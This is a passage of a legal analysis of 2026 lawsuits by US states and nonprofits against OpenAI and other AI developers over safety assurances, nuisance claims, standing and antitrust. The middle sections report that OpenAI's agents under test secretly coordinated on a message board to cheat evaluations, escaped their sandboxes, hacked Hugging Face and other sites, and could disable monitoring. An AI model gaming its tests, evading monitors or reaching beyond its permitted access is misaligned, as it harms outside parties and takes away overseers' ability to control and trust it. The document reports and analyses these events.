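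Florida also revisits OpenAI's promise to devote 20% of its computing power to controlling superintelligent AI. It alleges that the team doing this work received only 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest machines with the worst chips. If true, this would be useful evidence that OpenAI never seriously tried to keep the promise. Yet Florida leaves the promise out of its list of deceptive representations, perhaps because few people consider a company's research budget when choosing a chatbot.

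The suit names chief executive Sam Altman personally, alleging that he directed or approved the conduct. The most relevant allegation is that he overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. The complaint also details how colleagues and directors accused him of lying to them. These accusations may damage his credibility, but misleading a board is not the same as misleading consumers. Florida brought its separate fraud claim only against OpenAI.

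OpenAI moved Florida's case to federal court, but in September a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked into other organisations' servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

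### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, then let it reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and help people plan violence.

The deception claims centre on OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT is safe. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused OpenAI of "lying to Iowans" by making that claim while the chatbot coached people to commit suicide. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

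OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and models adapted to users' ages. In August it had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. It also said that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Averages are weak evidence about the small number of vulnerable users at the centre of these cases. "Industry-leading" is also a new claim about safety, which a state could ask OpenAI to substantiate.

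Separate suits in eight courts are expensive to defend and could produce conflicting rulings. They also give the states eight chances to obtain OpenAI's documents. An investigation of the company by 42 states, led by New York, may produce more evidence.

### How far the Meta precedent reaches

Section 230 should be less of an obstacle to claims against OpenAI than it was to claims against Meta. Users wrote the messages that harmed children on Instagram, while OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's answers. The statute does not protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, so OpenAI would struggle to argue that a conversation about suicide is somebody else's content. It would have a better argument when ChatGPT only quotes a web page. Appeals courts have not settled how the law applies to chatbots, but a claim about OpenAI's advertising would not depend on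 the answer.

OpenAI is more likely to rely on the First Amendment. It can argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that a state may not punish the company for their content. In May 2025, at an early stage of a suit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's output was speech. That ruling doesn't bind the state courts hearing these cases. The argument is much weaker for statements OpenAI made to sell ChatGPT, because a state can ban misleading commercial speech.

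Some of OpenAI's defences in private lawsuits would not help it much here. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argues that it is not responsible for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Those arguments could defeat a defective-design claim, but Florida's consumer law covers services as well as goods, and the state can seek an injunction against a deceptive statement without proving that it caused a particular crime.

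The states may have trouble matching New Mexico's evidence. Meta's estimate that 100,000 children were harassed each day was internal, which made the contrast with its public assurances especially damaging. OpenAI published a comparable figure itself in October 2025, estimating that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people a week. Because OpenAI published the figure, it can argue that it hid nothing. The states would do better to find out how often the model responded badly, whether OpenAI knew, and what it was telling parents at the time.

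The precedent is weakest for the most ambitious remedies. Besides penalties and changes to ChatGPT, the eight states want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are "aligned with human values", according to a Reuters report quoted by Platformer. New Mexico's judge would not order changes to Meta's algorithms even after a jury had found 75,000 violations. A court that found OpenAI's claims about teenagers false could readily order it to stop making them, and perhaps to add protections for teenagers, but stopping research on self-improving models would have little connection to that deception. An order to align a model with human values would also be at least as vague as the "reasonably designed" security programme that the court rejected in *LabMD*.

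## California's lawsuit over OpenAI's assurances about internal testing

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its assurances about how it tests unreleased models. The lawsuit challenges what OpenAI said about its research. The eight states want to restrict OpenAI's research on self-improving models, but the statements they call deceptive were about ChatGPT's safety for its users. California's case appears to have come closer than any other American case to enforcing a safety pledge about severe risks. It is also an unusual consumer case, because many of the people Bonta says OpenAI endangered never bought or used its products.

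### The attack on Hugging Face

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. It ran them as agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) inside "sandboxes" (test environments that should have had no internet access). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported OpenAI's account that the agents set up a secret message board and swapped ideas for cheating on the tests. They eventually found a way onto the internet. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that in July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, allegedly to steal the answers.

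California alleges that about 1,200 agents used the message board and roughly 700 joined the attack, which lasted two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, compiled a timeline from OpenAI's disclosures. The agents had been using the message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the hacking tests three days later.

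Besides the Hugging Face attack, California lists incidents at the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). In another incident, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had found signs of the agents on 12 more websites.

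Other states had responded before California sued. In early August, Iowa led a coalition of 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" test environment was secure or isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They told the company to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it could show they were safe. They also suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California did not sign the letter. Five of the 15 states sued OpenAI in October, but over harm to ChatGPT's users.

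### The assurances and the facts alleged against them

The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* paraphrases OpenAI's assurances without quoting or dating them. Reports of the later parts connect one assurance to the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework. The table combines the introduction with details from *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Headwaters Wire and Boone, 2026).

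| Alleged assurance | Source and date | Facts alleged against it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI robustly monitors its models and oversees experiments constantly | Preparedness Framework (last updated April 2025), for continuous monitoring; otherwise undated public statements | OpenAI never set up the monitoring the framework called for; it learned of the attack from the victim; agents in use inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring |
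| Its sandboxes are strong enough to stop models breaking out | Undated statements to users and the public | Hundreds of agents reached the internet; OpenAI continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak |
| It keeps experimental tests under strict control | Undated statements to the public | It removed safeguards that it builds into released models; it ignored or missed signs of escape; it lost control of agents more than 80 times |
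| It applies appropriate safeguards throughout development | Repeated statements to users and the public, undated | It broke its own internal policies; it developed models that cheat, hide misbehaviour and attack outsiders |

The figure of more than 80 incidents may be the state's best evidence, because California says OpenAI admitted it to the attorney general's office. OpenAI had publicly reported only 27, according to *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). The difference could support a claim that OpenAI misled people by omission.

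But the total is a poor measure of how serious the incidents were. As Rijo points out, Bonta's press release describes "at least 80 cyber incidents", whereas the complaint counts losses of control and describes only some of them as attacks on outsiders. An agent that ignored an instruction without leaving its sandbox might count as a loss of control, but it would be weak evidence that the sandboxes were insecure. The dates matter too, because an escape in May is better evidence against an assurance OpenAI gave in June than against one it gave the year before.

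### The two claims

California brings two claims, one under its Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and one for public nuisance. It does not bring a claim under SB 53, the state's newer law on AI safety statements.

Under the UCL, the state needs to prove only that a practice was either unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. A practice can be unfair without any false statement, and courts often decide whether it is by weighing its harm against its usefulness. California could therefore lose its argument about OpenAI's assurances and still argue that testing dangerous models in a weak sandbox was unfair.

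If the state wins, the court can issue an injunction and impose civil penalties. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices, a remedy California has let its attorney general seek in UCL cases since 2024. The state does not need to show that it was injured, unlike the nonprofit plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which was filed four days earlier.

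To prove public nuisance, California must show that OpenAI created or helped create a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and that the interference affects a considerable number of people. A nuisance claim usefully complements a deception claim because escaped agents could endanger a company that runs a website even if it had never heard of OpenAI's sandboxes.

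The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger or pay for its removal. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court largely upheld an order requiring three companies to pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous. OpenAI's link to the harm is more direct because its own agents carried out the attacks. For OpenAI, abatement might mean stronger sandboxes and monitors that run during every test. Abatement would not include civil penalties or compensation for Hugging Face.

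California may struggle to show that the danger is public and ongoing. A break-in at one company looks more like a private wrong, which is presumably why the state stresses the attacks on RubyGems and Wikimedia, whose services millions of people depend on. OpenAI can also argue that it has fixed the problem. On 25 September it announced a pause in training its most capable models, which ended on 1 October. The state answers that OpenAI itself reported in October that its agents could disable monitoring.

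### What the penalties could add up to

According to Rijo, California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The two named defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, the business that sells ChatGPT, and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. If a court found four statements about testing misleading, held both defendants liable, and counted each statement as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $20,000.

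California courts can also count violations by the number of readers. In *People v. Superior Court (Olson)* (1979), an appeals court reasoned that a misleading newspaper advertisement was at least one violation, plus another for each person who read or responded to it. If 20,000 Californians had read one of OpenAI's statements, the maximum penalty would be about $100 million. Counting each of 80 losses of control as a separate unfair act, by contrast, would produce a maximum of $400,000.

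ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but probably few have read about how OpenAI tests unreleased models. A false claim in a technical document could therefore lead to a much smaller penalty than one on a product page, even if the technical claim concerned a greater danger. The judge must impose a penalty for each violation but can set it well below $2,500 after considering factors such as how serious and deliberate the conduct was.

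Bonta could have asked for a second set of penalties under California's false advertising law, which has its own penalty for each violation. The California Attorney General used that law in a case against the carmaker Hyundai. To use it against OpenAI, the state would have had to show that the company knew, or should have known, that its statements were misleading.

### Weak points in the deception claim

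Few people choose a chatbot because of how its maker tests the next one, so OpenAI will probably argue that its assurances were immaterial even if they were wrong. California's Supreme Court has been fairly generous to plaintiffs on materiality. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), it let customers sue over locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts or were made partly with foreign labour. The locks may have worked well, but the court recognised that some buyers care how and where a company makes its products. The state will still need evidence that OpenAI's customers care about its testing.

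Business customers are the most promising source of that evidence. They give OpenAI confidential data, and some let its agents work inside their systems. According to Not For Private Gain, the escaped agents read hundreds of the company's stored credentials. A bank deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its records has an obvious reason to ask whether the company can contain its experiments.

The argument is weaker for people who were never customers. OpenAI's statements may have reassured a website owner, but she had no purchase to reconsider. If OpenAI was mainly addressing regulators and researchers, it could also argue that the statements were not commercial speech under the test from the Nike case and so have stronger First Amendment protection.

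A court might treat OpenAI's assurances of "robust" monitoring and "strict" control as puffery, but "constant" oversight is a factual claim that California could disprove with the company's logs. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to Not For Private Gain. That admission would badly damage a claim to monitor every test, but would matter much less if OpenAI had promised only to monitor models its staff were using for ordinary work, since a model under test is arguably not in use. California will have to produce the original statements, because the words in its introduction may be its lawyers' own.

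The Preparedness Framework is easier to identify, but if it only set out what OpenAI's staff should do, OpenAI could rely on the reasoning in *Barber v. Nestlé*, where the judge refused to treat a supplier code as a guarantee that suppliers obeyed it. The state would have a stronger case if OpenAI had said that the monitoring was already in place.

California must also show when each statement became false. OpenAI could have called its sandboxes secure in 2025 without knowing of any way for a model to escape. The UCL does not excuse honest mistakes, but a court might read "secure" as a claim about the precautions OpenAI had taken, not a guarantee that no model would ever escape. The state has a stronger case over anything OpenAI said, or left on its website, after it found signs of trouble in May and June 2026. One employee later admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a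 while", according to Not For Private Gain.

OpenAI holds the records that could settle the dates. Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September, and California alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". According to Stanciuc, the state says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Now that the state has sued, it can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over more.

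### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem all the major AI labs have identified. He said that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoena.

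OpenAI is right that the problem extends beyond one company. Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, although only after the companies had accidentally left them outside a sandbox. This could help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, where a judge has to decide what was reasonable. It is little help against the deception claim, because a lab that told customers it could reliably contain its models would still have misled them if no lab could.

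The independent reports are less reassuring than Pusateri's statement suggests. METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the attack. In a September letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and given the two organisations data on only one week. A later assurance based on their reports could be misleading if OpenAI did not mention these limits.

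### The October 2025 agreement

Bonta already had a written agreement with OpenAI that covered safety. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, so the company's plan to restructure its for-profit arm had to pass his review. In September 2025, he and Delaware's attorney general warned OpenAI's board that safety was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

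On 27 October 2025, OpenAI and Bonta's office signed the agreement, published as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI accepted a list of terms, and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. He said in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured "safety will be prioritized". The table lists the main safety terms.

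| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | How it bears on the July attack |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' priorities | The business's charter requires its board to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security issues | Could cover a decision to resume testing, if the board made one |
| Safety and Security Committee | A committee of the nonprofit reviews safety practices in developing and releasing models, with an effective right of approval | Covers internal testing, but sets no standard for it |
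| Power to stop a release | The committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | The agents were running on models still under test |
| Reducing risk | OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others" | Applies to development, but names no measure |
| Information | Annual public reports, regular meetings with the attorney general and notice of material changes to the committee's authority | No specific duty to report an escape |

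These terms mostly determine who makes decisions about safety, and none requires a particular kind of sandbox or monitor. The clause on reducing risk comes closest to a duty to test safely, but a judge would have as much trouble enforcing it as the *LabMD* court foresaw with a "reasonably designed" security programme.

Neither of California's two claims is for breach of the agreement. But Rijo quotes the state's allegation that the Foundation is responsible for "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of the business, and the agreement describes the committee's authority in almost the same words. The allegation helps explain why the Foundation is a defendant.

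The agreement avoids some difficulties of a deception claim. Bonta would not have to prove that OpenAI's promises mattered to customers, or even that anyone else had read them, because OpenAI made them to the state in return for something the company wanted. OpenAI also cannot withdraw from the agreement without his written consent, whereas it can usually drop a voluntary pledge by announcing the change. The San Francisco court hears disputes over the terms.

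But the agreement covers only what OpenAI accepted in negotiations, while deception law covers anything it tells consumers. The agreement sets no penalty for a breach, and because it is not a court order, OpenAI would be in contempt only if it disobeyed a later ruling. The agreement also doesn't protect OpenAI from the current lawsuit, because both sides reserved their rights in other litigation.

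The agreement could also support a different kind of misrepresentation claim. Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate information and left out no material facts. If OpenAI had misdescribed its testing during his review, he could say that he relied on that description when he promised not to object. The escapes California has described came later, though, so they don't by themselves show that OpenAI misled him in 2025.

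The easiest term to enforce may be a board requirement that has little to do with testing. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware imposed a similar condition, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not yet named anyone.

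It is much harder to tell whether the committee did its job. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, so it does sometimes use its powers. But as of September, OpenAI had not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escape before the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Bonta would need to know that before he could accuse the committee of failing to act.

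## The nonprofits' lawsuit against five AI companies, and who may sue

Bonta does not have to show that OpenAI injured California, but private plaintiffs must usually show that a company's conduct hurt them in particular. This requirement may be the first obstacle for four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. The plaintiffs are Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the children's safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the suit for them.

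### What the nonprofits want to stop

The nonprofits are suing under California's UCL. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- having AI systems improve themselves
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
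- deploying AI that its developer could lose control of

The nonprofits want an order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best one on the day the nonprofits sued, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The order would also bar the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The companies could presumably keep selling their existing models.

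The suit is based on danger rather than broken promises. None of the five practices is a false statement, and a developer that had never made a safety pledge could face the same claims. The nonprofits say the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm, but they offer this as a reason to stop the work and do not accuse anyone of promising a better one.

A practice is unlawful under the UCL if it breaks some other law. No statute bans building superintelligence, so the plaintiffs rely on public nuisance law. Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026) reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property, including computer systems. Anyone suing directly for public nuisance in California must have suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. The title of the complaint mentions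 only the UCL, so the nonprofits may hope to avoid that rule by suing under it.

### The executives' warnings

Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies they are suing. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, who compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

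These warnings help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular model will cause a catastrophe. Amodei's 25% is a personal guess about the whole future of AI. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI.

The warnings would also hinder a deception claim, because it is hard to accuse a company of hiding a danger that its chief executive has repeatedly described in interviews. A plaintiff would have to find a narrower reassurance, such as a claim that test environments were secure, and show that it was false.

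The recent incidents give the nonprofits better evidence of harm. Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs list OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. A judge could find some of these incidents unlawful and still think the right remedy is better containment, not a freeze on all more capable models at five companies.

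### Proposition 64 and reliance

Before 2004, anyone could bring a UCL suit on behalf of the general public, as Marc Kasky did against Nike. Some lawyers abused the rule by suing thousands of small businesses, such as garages and restaurants, over trivial violations and offering to settle for a few thousand dollars. In November 2004, Californians passed Proposition 64, which limits private suits to people who have "lost money or property as a result of" the unfair practice but leaves public prosecutors' powers unchanged.

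Two California Supreme Court decisions explain what this means for someone who believed a false claim. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), smokers accused cigarette companies of lying for decades about addiction and disease. The court held that a plaintiff who alleges deception must have relied on the false claim, but it need not be her only reason for buying. If the claim was material, a court can infer that she relied on it. A plaintiff exposed to a long advertising campaign does not have to identify the particular advertisements that persuaded her. In a class action, only the named plaintiffs have to prove reliance.

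In *Kwikset*, the 2011 case about locks labelled "Made in U.S.A.", the court held that a buyer has lost money if she would not have bought the product, or would have paid less for it, had she known the truth. It rejected the company's argument that the buyers had lost nothing because their locks worked.

A subscriber could use both cases against an AI developer. She would have to say truthfully that she saw the safety pledge before she paid and that it affected her decision. *Tobacco II* might help her if the developer had advertised itself as the safe choice for years, though few AI companies have advertised safety as heavily as cigarette companies advertised smoking. The case would not help her much if the pledge was a sentence on page 12 of a safety framework.

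### Can the nonprofits show an injury?

The four nonprofits say that the companies' work on more capable AI forced them to redirect resources from activities they had already planned, not that the companies misled them into buying anything. EconoTimes attributes this claim specifically to Irreplaceable, which says it shifted resources from other work to AI risks.

This argument comes from *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to the insurer Aetna's policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. Under Proposition 64, an organisation cannot rely on its members' injuries to sue. But the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to the policy, for instance by advising doctors and writing to regulators. The California Supreme Court held that such staff time could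 count as lost money or property.

The court set conditions, which the law firm GMSR quotes. The organisation must have a "bona fide, preexisting mission" that the practice threatens, and its costs must be independent of the lawsuit and preparations for it. Midpage's *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc* notes that in an earlier case, *Two Jinn*, an appeals court refused to count money a company spent investigating a competitor to gather evidence.

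The AI companies could use these conditions against different plaintiffs in opposite ways. They can argue that the Alliance for Secure AI diverted nothing by working on the dangers of AI, since it exists to do that work. Heat Initiative has an older and narrower mission, so the companies can ask how research on self-improving models threatened it. The plaintiffs' best answer would be a dated budget or staffing plan showing that a group dropped a project after a particular incident. If one of the four has such a record, that would probably be enough to let the case proceed.

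The plaintiff must also tie a loss to each defendant, because the loss must be "a result of" the practice it challenges. A group that cancelled a project so it could deal with OpenAI's escaped agents has a plausible claim against OpenAI, but it would need to show a different loss to sue Google. It may also struggle to connect any past expense to superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

Even if the nonprofits have standing, a judge may think the order they want should be left to lawmakers. California courts can decline to use the UCL to settle complicated questions of economic policy. The order would also need to define "more capable". A new model might be better at mathematics but worse at hacking than its predecessor, and a judge would need a way to tell whether releasing it was contempt of court. Lawyers interviewed two months earlier for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were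 doubtful about suits to prevent a future catastrophe.

### Federal courts

The nonprofits would find it much harder to sue in federal court, because the Constitution allows federal judges to hear only cases brought by plaintiffs with a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could seek damages over the false alerts. The other 6,332 had faced a risk of harm that never materialised. The court said that someone facing an imminent and substantial risk of harm could still seek an injunction.

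Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to AI. One court dismissed claims by users of Google's Gemini who complained that it "could be used to track their data", because they had not identified any data it had actually taken, according to Inside Class Actions. A more direct precedent is a suit by Tamlyn Hunt, an AI safety advocate in Hawaii, who asked a judge to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted certain safety measures. Hunt alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its commitment to safety, according to Mealey's *Woman Claiming OpenAI Abandoned Safety Efforts Says Congress Left AI To States* (2025). In September 2025, the judge dismissed the case for lack of standing but let Hunt revise most of the claims. Hunt had argued that expertise in AI safety created a personal stake, but Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) lists earlier cases holding that expertise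 is not enough.

Diverted resources are unlikely to establish standing in federal court either. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors' groups said they had spent heavily on opposing the government's rules for an abortion drug. The Supreme Court replied that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". The California decision in *Aetna* came a year earlier, but it interprets a state statute, so it still governs UCL cases in state court. If the AI companies managed to move the nonprofits' case to federal court and then showed that the plaintiffs had no standing there, the federal court would usually send the case back to state court in San Francisco.

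Competitors can also sue in federal court under the Lanham Act, which is mainly a trademark law but also covers false advertising. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited these suits to plaintiffs whose sales or commercial reputation the false advertising had harmed. Consumers cannot sue under the act. A competitor does not have to show that it believed the advertisement. It can ask for an injunction, compensation for its losses and sometimes the advertiser's profits.

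### The District of Columbia

The District of Columbia's consumer protection law, which Earth Island used against Coca-Cola, makes it much easier for advocacy groups to sue. They don't need to have been injured themselves if they have a sufficient connection to consumers' interests. The District's highest court confirmed this in *Animal Legal Defense Fund v. Hormel Foods* (2021), where an animal welfare group challenged advertisements for "Natural Choice" meats.

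Public Citizen has its headquarters in Washington and has represented consumers since the 1970s, so it could probably satisfy the rule easily. But the District's law covers deceptive and unfair trade practices towards consumers, so it suits a group that has found a false claim on a sales page better than one that wants to stop companies from building dangerous models. That may be partly why the four nonprofits chose San Francisco, where most of the companies also have their headquarters or large offices.

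### One false pledge and five possible plaintiffs

Suppose a developer's sales page says that outside experts test every model before release, but the developer releases its newest model without that testing. An agent running on the model then breaks into a stranger's online shop and shuts it down for a week. The table shows where five plaintiffs could sue over the pledge.

| Plaintiff | California state court | Federal court | District of Columbia court |
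|---|---|---|---|
| Free user | Probably not, because she paid nothing | No, unless the model harmed her in some other way | Doubtful on her own, though an organisation could sue on behalf of users like her |
| Paying subscriber | Yes, if the pledge influenced her purchase | Yes, on the same facts | Yes, if she bought the subscription there |
| Shop owner who never used the model | Yes over the break-in, but not over the pledge | The same | The same |
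| Rival developer | Doubtful, because the pledge did not deceive it | Yes, under the Lanham Act, if it lost customers | Probably not, because the law protects consumers |
| Advocacy group | Yes, if it spent money responding before it prepared to sue | Probably not | Yes, on consumers' behalf |

Although the shop owner has suffered the most, her claim over the pledge is the weakest because she never read it and bought nothing. She would do better to sue for negligence. The pledge might still help as evidence, since a company that advertised outside testing would find it awkward to argue that such testing was unnecessary.

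The subscriber has the clearest claim, but the terms of service may send her to arbitration. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce terms that stopped customers from seeking an injunction to protect the public, whether in court or in arbitration. The subscriber's own loss is also small. Suppose a million people each paid $20 a month for a year, or $240 million in total, and evidence showed that outside testing made the service worth 5% more. Restitution would then be about $12 each, or $12 million in total, which would make the case worth bringing as a class action.

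Subscribers have already got this far with a different kind of claim. A federal magistrate judge allowed part of a proposed class action over how much use Anthropic's most expensive Claude plans include, calling the advertising "plausibly misleading", according to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*. Someone who pays for extra usage obviously cares how much she gets, but a subscriber suing over outside tests would find it harder to prove that she cared about them.

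The rival developer can afford the lawsuit and understands the technology well enough to know what a proper test involves. It could point to large customers that had asked both companies about outside testing and then chosen the one that made the false claim. But it has probably made safety pledges too, and if it sued, the defendant could demand its testing records. This may explain why AI developers have mostly criticised one another's safety practices in public instead of in court.

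### The antitrust suit over slowing down

A developer can also face a lawsuit for doing what it said it would. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together and put more effort into safety. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in federal court in California, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

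The subscribers argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to "pace the frontier", a phrase in Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Competition normally pushes each company to improve its models quickly, so customers get less for their money if the companies agree to slow down. The subscribers do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies determine how safe it is.

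The plaintiffs must first prove an agreement. Antitrust law allows rivals to reach the same decision separately, and an executive can praise an essay without agreeing to delay a model. But the executives answered one another in public, and plaintiffs in such cases usually start with less evidence than that. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" for some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs can use Amodei's remark to show that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's to suggest that they went ahead anyway.

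If there was an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. The AI companies could try to distinguish a shared testing standard, which may help customers compare products, from an agreement to delay releasing better models, since courts are usually more tolerant of standards.

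The subscribers must also show that the agreement harmed them or was about to. They sued within a week of the essay, when the companies had hardly had time to slow down and subscription prices had not obviously changed. Still, their claimed injury is more familiar than the nonprofits'. They paid for a product and say that an agreement between its sellers will make the product worse.

A company that promises on its own to pause development, as Anthropic did in 2023, does not face this problem, because this part of antitrust law applies only to agreements.

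## California's SB 53 and false statements about safety frameworks

Ordinary deception law offers little to people who were never a developer's customers. California's SB 53 partly addresses that problem by requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models.

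### Whom the law covers

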